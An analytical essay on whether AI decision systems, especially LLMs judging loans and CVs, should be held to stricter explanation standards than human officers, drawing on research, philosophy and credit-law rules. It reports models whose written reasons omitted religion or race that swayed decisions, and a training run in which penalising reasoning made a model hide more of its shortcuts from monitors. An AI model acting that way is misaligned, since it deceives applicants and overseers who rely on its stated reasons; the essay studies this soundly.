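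Telling a model to be open does not guarantee a true explanation. Telling the models beforehand to report any hints raised the reporting rate to 100%, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. Part of this may be measurement error, because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint", so "I see no hints" would have counted. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow misleading cues more often.

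### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test confuses incomplete reasoning with false reasoning, since any short explanation leaves things out. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the cue test with three dots, the model changed its answer in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases, the answer had depended on the reasoning. They also found that a cue can affect the answer by changing the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

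In another test, they had the models answer each question many times. If reasoning leaves out a cue only for lack of space, some attempts should mention it. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor's opinion was close to 90%. For the other two models, it stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for cues hidden in data tags or visual marks. Most of these experiments used small models, though Zaman and Srivastava report similar findings for larger ones.

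They are right that leaving out a cue does not make the rest of the reasoning false. However, an applicant normally receives one explanation, not sixteen. If the bank's model cites high debts but omits that the applicant's religion was the deciding factor, the explanation leaves out the fact that would have given the applicant grounds to contest the decision.

### Loan decisions that turned on religion

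Researchers have found similar omissions in decisions about people, a less artificial test than planting cues in exam questions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models from 2025 on invented loan applications, real CVs and invented university applications. Another language model suggested attributes that might matter and, for each one, wrote two versions of each application meant to differ only in that attribute. The researchers looked for any attribute that shifted decisions significantly but was cited in the tested model's reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

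Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other on the stated grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

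Five of the seven models favoured women by about two points in the loan task, usually without citing gender. Two models also approved formally worded applications more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. The method seems fairly reliable, since it found 34 of 40 preferences that the researchers had instructed a model not to reveal. But Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended attribute. They also use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

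Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts much more often than the other models, sometimes to call them irrelevant to the loan. This is more open than leaving them out, but the claim that they were irrelevant may be false, and a false denial can mislead a reader as easily as silence.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, changing these signs changed the decision, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the steps to reach an answer. Screening a CV doesn't require such steps, and plausible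 reasons for either decision are easy to find.

### Penalising what a model writes

A developer who reads about shortcuts in a model's reasoning may want to penalise the model for writing about them. Google reported the effect of such a penalty in October 2026, when it released the safety documents for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The figures are from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

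In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the penalty applied to the written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a period at the start and 126 in an equal period at the end. The number it mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it took silently rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts, even though the model was taking more.

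In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence, although from one small run, that the penalty caused the decline. It also means that how a developer trains a model affects how faithful its stated reasons are, so a bank cannot assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

### Whether models can report their internal states

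A model could give true reasons if it had reliable access to its own internal states and reported them accurately. These states are its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for such access by adding the pattern of numbers that represents a known concept to a model's activations, instead of putting the concept in its prompt. He then measured how this affected what the model reported about its own state. The models sometimes reported that a concept was present and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but even their success depended on the situation.

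Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such conclusions are premature. They re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did just as well, so the models could have succeeded without any inside knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson made the same comparison between participants and outsiders. Singh and colleagues also found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to the input, which suggests that they detect that something is unusual but not where it comes from.

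Later work supports a limited form of access. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts four conditions for an introspective report:

- The report is accurate.
- It would change if the internal state changed.
- The model does not infer the state from text it has already written.
- The report comes from a representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

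When the researchers altered activations but kept the visible text the same, the reports changed, so the text cannot have been their only source. The last condition is harder to establish because it concerns how the model processes the information internally.

Other findings differ on whether language models can report accurately on themselves. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count one model's correct inference of its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, as a minimal case of introspection. They do not count another model's account of how it wrote a piece of creative text as introspection. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that seemed to predict its own behaviour using information its past behaviour did not reveal. But it also cites a 2025 study in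 which models' judgments about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, and it calls the overall evidence mixed.

Even if a model could reliably detect a planted concept, an applicant would need much more from its explanation. The model might correctly report that its activations contain the concept of debt but be unable to identify whether debt or religion decided the application.

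### Checking a reason from the inside

Researchers do not have to rely on the model's own report, because they can examine and change the activations directly. Karvonen and Marks did this with models whose internal numbers are public. They averaged the activations for texts that signalled one race, did the same for the other, and took the difference, which gives a direction in the space of activations. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

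v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. The midpoint between the two groups' averages along u is b. If those averages are 2 and 6, b is 4, and an activation at 5.5 moves back by 1.5, to 4. After this edit, an activation's position along u no longer shows which group it belongs to.

When the prompt included information about a real company, one model had favoured Black candidates by 11 percentage points, despite instructions not to discriminate. The edit reduced such gaps to below 2.5 points in every model tested, and usually below 1. It also worked on CVs that signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni network, which is evidence that the models had responded to race in those CVs, even if a model's stated reason would have been the value of the network.

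This kind of check can expose a reason the model left out. But a decision that changes after the edit does not prove that race alone was responsible, because the direction may include other characteristics that go along with race. The edit also lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points. Researchers have to choose which concept to look for, so finding no effect of race would not show that the model gave its true reason.

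### What this does to the equal opacity argument

Zerilli and colleagues' argument depended on models providing something like a person's reasons. Language models now do this far better than a list of weights could. They can explain why a loan was refused instead of approved, pick out one or two causes, and respond to what the applicant says next. Their reasons also fail as people's do, by citing respectable considerations and omitting others. Someone who rejects these reasons merely because they might not be the real ones would have to reject many human explanations too.

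Peters objects that giving reasons commits people to acting on them. This objection needs some adjustment, because a language model's written reasoning can affect the answer that follows it. The reasoning does not normally affect decisions about other applicants, because the next file arrives in a new conversation without the earlier reasoning. In Google's training run, pressure on what the model wrote did not make its conduct match its words, and seems to have made the two diverge.

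The larger difference is that outsiders with the means to run tests can find out more about how a language model makes decisions than about how a person does, even if both are equally unreliable when they explain themselves. A loan officer who sees the same file twice, with only the applicant's religion changed, will probably remember it, but a language model can assess both versions thousands of times with no memory of having seen them.

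Such testing can also produce a result that is harder to use than a reason. Suppose a bank runs two versions of an applicant's file through its model 10,000 times each. The model approves the version with the applicant's real religion 4,000 times and the version with another religion 4,370 times. Religion clearly affects the model's decisions, but as many as 5,630 of the 6,000 refusals could have happened anyway. The bank would know that its model is faulty but could not tell this applicant whether religion caused the refusal. An applicant who has only the letter about high debts would not know that there was anything to test.

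## Whether equal opacity would call for equal standards

Suppose a bank's model and its loan officers were equally opaque, because no amount of testing could tell the bank more about the model than about the officers. Zerilli and colleagues would then hold both to the same standard, because their fourth premise ties the demand for transparency to the stakes of a decision, not to who or what makes it. Kempt et al. call the underlying idea "relative explainability", meaning that how much it matters to explain a model depends on how it compares with our other methods of explaining decisions. On the rival view, "absolute explainability", explanations are valuable in themselves, however badly people explain their own decisions. But even someone who accepts the relative view can reject equal standards if people and models differ in some other way that matters. Critics have suggested five such differences.

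### Familiar errors and strange ones

In *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill (2024) does not dispute that models can be as transparent as people, but objects that they are opaque in a different way. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, in similar environments, and are much the same from one person to the next. Models change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. According to Hill, what matters is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are, and people do better on all three.

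Hill's most extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because it has found a strange way to follow its instructions. Human minds are opaque too, but no human decision-maker would do that. A more ordinary example is racism. Hill expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, while models may develop new forms of racism and new ways to hide them. If models can give plausible reasons, that could make this worse by disguising what would otherwise alarm people. Hill adds that if new kinds of humans were as varied and unpredictable as models, we should not entrust decisions to them either, so the stricter standard is not a prejudice against machines.

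Zerilli and colleagues say they are inclined to join those who want opaque AI to be more transparent, and they object only to demands for a kind of transparency that people could not provide. Hill overstates their conclusion as the claim that it is a mistake to want more transparency from opaque AI. But Hill's point also counts against the weaker conclusion, since reasons that are good enough from a loan officer might not be good enough from a model that makes unfamiliar mistakes.

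The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman describe a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans. It had learned to recognise images labelled PORTABLE, which came from a portable scanner, because patients with pneumonia were more likely to have had that kind of scan. Radiologists make mistakes too, but their colleagues know what kinds to expect, and no hospital would think to check whether a radiologist was diagnosing patients from the label.

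However, human decisions are less uniform than Hill suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and on the tools that predict defendants' behaviour, and cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though the courts had assigned the cases at random. Hill could fairly answer that lawyers already expect some judges to be harsher than others. But that reply relies on human faults being familiar, and does not show that they are uniform or that they are safe for the asylum seeker who draws a harsh judge.

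### One model in place of many people

Another difference is scale. Creel and Hellman report that more than a third of Fortune 100 companies screened job candidates with the same product, HireVue. They do not think a single employer wrongs applicants by rejecting them under an arbitrary rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. An employer that chooses staff badly mostly fails to serve its own interests. But if the same rule shuts someone out of much of the job market, the harm is serious enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. This can happen even if employers buy different products, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

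Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, for a total of 1,000 wrong rejections. If each employer has its own recruiter and the recruiters' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model, the same 100 people receive all 1,000 rejections and none of them gets a job. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so their errors overlap, though seldom this completely.

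Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people also make decisions that affect millions, such as the judges of a national supreme court, whose rulings bind every citizen. In their view, a wider effect just means higher stakes, and high stakes call for strict scrutiny whether a court or a model makes the decision.

The reply works only if one measures the stakes by adding up what happened to each applicant. Taken one at a time, the 1,000 rejections look equally serious whether ten recruiters or one model made them. A regulator that went by the stakes of a single decision would therefore examine the shared model no more closely than one recruiter. If it went by the total effect, it would examine the model far more closely, and many models would then face a stricter standard than most people do, even though the rule did not mention machines.

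Often several models are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, and Creel and Hellman's own remedy is to choose among them at random. Suppose one model finds every good applicant except Juan, and another finds every good applicant except Alice. Ten employers that all use the first model will all reject Juan. If each instead picks one of the two at random for every decision, the chance that all ten reject him falls to (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and they lose no accuracy. The remedy has little to do with transparency, and it makes single decisions slightly harder to explain, because an employer that turned Juan down would have to add that the other model would have accepted him.

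### Nobody to punish

A loan officer who treats applicants unfairly can be dismissed or disgraced, but a model has no job or reputation to lose. Some people conclude that models need closer scrutiny to make up for this. Zerilli and colleagues answer that we threaten people with penalties because their motives can lead them to act wrongly. Models have no such motives, they argue, so penalties only bring people up to the standard that models already meet without them.

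This leaves out the people who make and sell models. That a model cannot be tempted is little reassurance when a company that knows its lending model is weak has a motive to hide the weakness. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats this kind of secrecy as an instance of a standard problem in economics, in which one party acts for another but knows more and wants something different. The paper also discusses deliberate opacity.

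Some models may also have something like an incentive. Zerilli and colleagues wrote in 2019 about systems that mostly scored or classified cases. Developers now train many models by rewarding them for results, which can encourage behavior the developers did not want. For example, signs of shortcuts in the solutions became more common during a small training run that Google reported alongside its Gemini 4 Argon model.

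Responsibility also has a purpose besides deterrence. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a judge's legitimacy rests on a system of accountability, in which the parties can appeal and the judge can face consequences for misconduct or gross errors. It asks what would replace this system if an AI decided a business dispute wrongly. A bank can answer by accepting responsibility for its model's refusals, as it does for its officers'. But then someone at the bank has to know enough about a refusal to defend or withdraw it.

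### Private minds and open designs

Günther and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy and machines do not. If a scanner could read from a loan officer's brain why the officer refused an application, many people would object to making officers use it, even if it helped applicants. Engineers who examine a model's activations do not invade the model's privacy. A bank could therefore examine its model more closely than its staff without believing that the staff are more trustworthy.

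Privacy protects an officer's thoughts much more than their official conduct. The bank can still review the officer's decisions, compare them across groups of applicants and test the officer with matched files, so the right to privacy does not excuse people from such tests. A model has no right to privacy, which removes one objection to finding out more about how it decides but does not show that an applicant is owed more when a model makes the decision.

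Günther and Kasirzadeh put more weight on control. They argue that people are accountable for more of an algorithm's decisions because engineers can change an algorithm more easily than they could change a brain.

A defender of equal standards could reply that banks also choose, train, supervise and dismiss their officers. And engineers can be responsible for a deep neural network's mistakes without being able to explain them.

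Still, control makes it easier to look for faults. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct. To discover this, the researchers had to collect extra case records and train models to imitate the judges. If an algorithm had been using addresses, they could have changed the address and run it again. A bank that can check its algorithm this easily has less excuse for not doing so.

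### The same audit for people and machines

Zerilli and colleagues do not want to leave models unsupervised. They propose two kinds of auditing, both of which can apply to people and machines:

- **Performance-based auditing** asks whether a decision-maker does the work properly. It can involve independent reviews, annual reports, published reasons, and compulsory further training for people or software upgrades for machines. Zerilli and colleagues call this the "Rolls Royce" standard.
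- **Accreditation-based auditing** asks whether a decision-maker has the right credentials, such as a degree for a person or a certificate obtained before purchase for a machine. This is cheaper and less demanding.

They place uses of algorithms on a scale according to the stakes. At the high end, parole decisions, medical screening and social work need strong performance audits and some form of certification. At the low end, accreditation may be enough for a program that ranks web pages or recommends films. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) observe in *Algorithmic decision-making* that people often use the stakes in a similar way to decide who has a right to an explanation.

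The proposal is sensible, but the same standard may require different tests. A hospital can infer a lot about a new radiologist from a medical degree, because people who pass the exams usually have related abilities that the exams did not cover. The pneumonia program could have passed an exam on scans from its own hospital and then failed elsewhere. To be as confident in the program as in the radiologist, the hospital would have to test it on more kinds of patients and equipment. Hill's point about unfamiliar errors therefore fits within Zerilli and colleagues' framework, because it explains why equal confidence requires more evidence about a machine.

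Medicine already has something like the certification they describe. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires many AI systems to meet safety and efficacy standards before entering the market. But the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the systems the agency approved between 2012 and 2020. A hospital that relied on the approval might not know whether a system had been trained on data from patients like its own.

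Equal standards could also mean asking more of people. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) says that when a government considers using AI, the public has every right to demand transparency about both the system and how officials use it. It suggests that such demands can make the whole justice system more transparent. Similarly, a bank that began auditing its model for unequal treatment might find it hard to justify never having audited its officers.

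### Whether models are now far better than people

Zerilli and colleagues allow an exception if machines become significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They write that a double standard would then probably be justified, because regulation should bring out the best that machines can do. They also ask why, apart from efficiency, anyone would adopt a machine that was no more accurate or fair than a person.

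Efficiency may justify holding machines to a lower standard than people. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that hospitals can sometimes be right to use a system that is slightly less accurate than a person. If the system is cheaper, the savings might do more good for other patients, and if it detects a deadly disease sooner, treatment can start in time. They accept that stronger considerations could outweigh both reasons. Because the comparison depends on which people are chosen, they use the best person who is reasonably available. A system might be worse than a leading specialist but better than anyone a rural clinic can find.

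Bail decisions offer a direct comparison. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge had to decide whether to release each arrested person on a signature or require a cash deposit. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores calculated from age and criminal history. In the other half, the researchers calculated the recommendation but did not show it to the judge:

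| | Score recommended signature | Score recommended cash |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge required a signature** | 510 | 195 |
| **Judge required cash** | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the score disagreed in 30% of these cases, and the score was harsher in about two thirds of the disagreements. These figures don't show which was right, because when the judge requires cash, nobody learns what the person would have done if released on a signature. But the cases were divided at random, so the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would have missed court or committed a crime if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore compare the judge's errors with and without the recommendation. For the score on its own, they could calculate only a range of possible results.

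Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The score alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. In particular, it would have required cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

This is good evidence against the exception for that score in that county, but it does not settle the question for machines in general. The data were interim, and the score is a simple published formula, not an opaque model. The language model dates from 2024 at the latest, and much more capable models have appeared since.

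Other evidence on bail is more favourable to machines. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges with a more complex model. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of missing court or being rearrested at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, the model could have cut such misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more misconduct, while reducing racial disparities. Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes. Letting a model decide the cases where judges made such mistakes improved on the judges' decisions. Whether a model should decide every case depended on how one weighed jailing people against releasing them.

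The more impressive model therefore did well in a simulation, while the simpler one did poorly in a courtroom trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one court or parole system that seemed to assess risk with advanced machine learning. So the exception may apply to some models that courts could adopt, but there is little evidence that it applies to the ones they use. In medicine, Mainz and colleagues cite a systematic review of bone and joint scans that found AI better than clinicians in 38% of studies, no different in 58% and worse in 3.8%. A regulator would have to decide for each task whether the exception applies.

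If machines can be more accurate than people, that is a reason for a bank or court to demand more accuracy from them, but not necessarily more explanation. The Psychologist reports a research team's warning that higher transparency standards for algorithms that outperform people could harm social welfare. London makes the same point about hospitals and less accurate models. A stricter standard of transparency makes more sense where it has few drawbacks, for example where an interpretable model performs just as well.

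### More explanation or more testing

Hill wants more transparency because models may fail in unfamiliar ways, but that danger is mainly a reason for more testing. If plausible explanations can hide a model's fault, requesting more may only produce others that hide it too. Testing the pneumonia program on scans from another hospital would have exposed its fault at once. Experts need access to a model's workings because they can sometimes find faults by inspecting them, as they did with asthma, but it does not follow that patients need an account of those workings.

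Engineers also control a model's design and can change it and run it again, so they should do this before the model decides real cases, and regulators should be able to check the results. Sellers have a motive to hide faults, which is a reason for someone else to run the tests.

Scale strengthens the case for both testing and explanation. One thorough test of a shared model protects everyone it scores. An applicant rejected by one recruiter can try another employer, but one rejected by a shared model may get the same answer everywhere. That applicant has more need to know what counted against them, because applying elsewhere won't get around an error in their file.

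The case for explanation is clearest when a person has to answer for a model's decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness and contestability better than seeing the algorithm's inner workings. Test results alone do not provide this understanding. A bank may know that its model judges 90% of applicants correctly and still be unable to answer an applicant who believes they are among the other 10%.

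## What the law requires human and automated decision-makers to explain

A bank's duty to explain a loan refusal depends on where the applicant lives. In Europe, it can also depend on whether a person or a model made the decision. American credit law has required reasons in both cases since the 1970s.

### When people have to give reasons

Judges normally have to explain their decisions. A US federal judge, for example, must state in open court the reasons for a sentence. Stated reasons let the losing side see why it lost and let an appeal court review the reasoning. Selbst and Barocas treat such explanations as the mark of a system in which authority rests on lawful process rather than on an unaccountable person.

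Officials' duties to explain their decisions vary more. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires a federal agency that denies a written application to state its grounds briefly, unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons. English law imposes no general duty on public authorities to give reasons, although particular statutes often require them to, as do the courts when they consider it necessary for fairness.

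None of these rules requires an account of what went on in the official's mind. In *Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that courts should not probe the mental processes behind a cabinet secretary's decision. A reviewing court looks at the stated reasons and the record, and usually questions the official only if there are strong signs of bad faith. This fits Zerilli and colleagues' view that the law accepts practical reasons from people without requiring the causes behind them.

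Criminal juries in England and the United States do not have to give reasons for their verdicts. In England, a juror who reveals the deliberations commits a crime, with narrow exceptions. American courts generally refuse to hear jurors' evidence about their deliberations, though in 2017 the Supreme Court made an exception for clear statements that a juror relied on racial bias to convict.

In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that juries may give verdicts without reasons, but held that the accused must still be able to understand why the jury convicted them. The judge's directions, or precise questions for the jury to answer, can make this possible. In that case the questions were too vague, and the court ruled against Belgium. The law therefore allows opaque decision-makers in some of the most serious cases, with other protections in place. This would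 not justify treating a model the same way if it lacked comparable protections.

The law does not require reasons for most private decisions. An employer who rejects an applicant on a first impression usually does not have to explain why, provided the decision was not discriminatory or otherwise unlawful. Lending in the United States is an important exception.

### The same duty for loan officers and models

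The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. A lender generally has 30 days to notify a consumer that it has refused their application, and must either give specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the "principal reason(s)". Under the regulation, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. A bank that told an applicant only about a score of 0.41 and a cutoff of 0.50 would break this rule.

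The duty to explain a credit decision falls on the lender, whether a person or a model makes it. The official commentary on Regulation B distinguishes "judgmental" systems, in which an officer weighs the file, from credit scoring systems. The reasons given must relate to factors the officer actually reviewed or, under a scoring system, to factors it actually scored. The law therefore holds people and models to the same standard, requiring the actual reasons in both cases.

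A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when information from a credit report contributed to the refusal. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent credit enquiries are among them. These duties also apply whether an officer or a program read the report. If an applicant's file contains someone else's missed payment, seeing the report may matter more than getting the list of reasons, because the report shows which lender recorded the payment.

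Neither law requires the lender to justify its reasons. According to the commentary, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lender could lawfully write "type of web browser" without further explanation. Selbst and Barocas conclude that these laws deal almost entirely with inscrutable models and do little about nonintuitive ones.

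### Four reasons out of eight

According to the commentary, giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Selbst and Barocas use an eight-factor example from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor to show how a short list can mislead. The problem is easy to reproduce with invented numbers.

Suppose a scorecard adds up points for eight factors and approves anyone who reaches 80. To pick the principal reasons, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, one of the methods the commentary accepts.

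| Factor | Average of those who just passed | This applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Years at current address | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Number of credit cards | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Income | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Savings | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Recent applications for credit | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | **80** | **48** | **32** |

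The lender lists the first four factors, and every item on the list is true. But an applicant who spent years bringing all four up to the average would have 68 points, and the lender would refuse the loan again, because those factors account for only 20 of the 32 missing points.

The list can also omit the easiest way to get the loan. If the scorecard gives up to 40 points for income, a much better-paid job could add 33 points and raise the total to 81, but the notice doesn't mention income. This scorecard just adds up points for each factor. A list of reasons is an even poorer guide to a model in which factors interact.

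The notice is therefore better for catching errors than for protecting against discrimination. An applicant who has lived at the same address for ten years will see that "years at current address" must be an error if it is listed as a reason. But one applicant's list doesn't show how the lender treats everyone else. The notice can also do more harm than good as advice on getting the next loan.

### Guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

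In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, issued Circular 2022-03, which explained how these duties applied to machine learning. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular covered lenders that use complex algorithms in any aspect of their credit decisions. The CFPB held that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. Lenders also had to be able to validate post hoc explanations, because these only approximate the model, and the CFPB warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

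Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample form in Regulation B, which offers a checklist of common reasons. A lender could not choose the closest reason on the form if its real reason was missing, and it could not give a reason that was too broad. For example, if it cut a customer's credit limit because of particular spending habits, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The CFPB withdrew them in a batch of 67 documents and, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), did not question the content of any of them in its notice. It was withdrawing them generally because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance, and it said it might reinstate some after a review.

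The Act and Regulation B did not change, so a lender still has to give specific and true reasons when a model refuses credit. But lenders no longer have the clearest official statement that an approximation needs checking. Babic and Cohen's worry about insincere explanations is a practical one for American lenders, because a bank's choice of settings can influence which factors look like the principal ones.

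### Meaningful information under the GDPR

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

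Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision, and recitals are part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Lawyers therefore argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

If a loan officer refuses an application without any automated score, none of these provisions requires the officer to say why. The applicant can still see and correct the personal data the bank holds. So the GDPR requires more explanation for automated decisions than for human ones, and much depends on which decisions count as automated.

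*SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), settled part of that question. A lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the businesses buying its scores made the decisions. As *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* explains, a court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether Article 22 applied to an agency that produced a score but did not grant or refuse the loan.

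The CJEU ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score, if the lender draws strongly on that score when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant a proper explanation, because the agency could say that it had made no decision and the lender could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. A bank therefore cannot avoid the GDPR by having an officer sign off on whatever outcome the score indicates. An officer who weighs the score against other evidence may still take the decision outside Article 22, but the court did not specify how much weighing is enough.

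The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose.

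The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out the answer, which the CJEU gave on 27 February 2025:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible.
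- If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot exclude access as a rule whenever trade secrets are at stake.

*The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a note from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, says that the company has to explain the algorithm instead.

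The judgment comes close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommend, since it requires an explanation based on the facts about the person, not a description of the software's parts. But it also requires the explanation to be faithful, as the words "actually applied" seem to exclude one that merely fits the score. By contrast, no court asks a judge to prove that the reasons given in a sentencing decision caused the sentence. The suggested counterfactual has the weaknesses that Barocas and colleagues identified, and the duty to reveal which data the company used is more likely to expose an error.

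The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### A right with a start date but few cases

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the right to an explanation also covers decisions that people make with a model's help. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the "main elements of the decision".

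Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. So if a bank's officer refused a loan after weighing a model's score with other evidence, Article 86 could require an explanation even if Article 22 of the GDPR did not. The phrase "main elements of the decision" suggests that the bank would have to explain the officer's part as well as the model's. Article 86 would not require an explanation if the officer had decided without a model.

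The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can create further exceptions. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, concludes that Article 86 does not apply whenever a person can get an explanation under the GDPR. A contribution published by AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have limited practical effect for that reason, and because it covers only high-risk systems.

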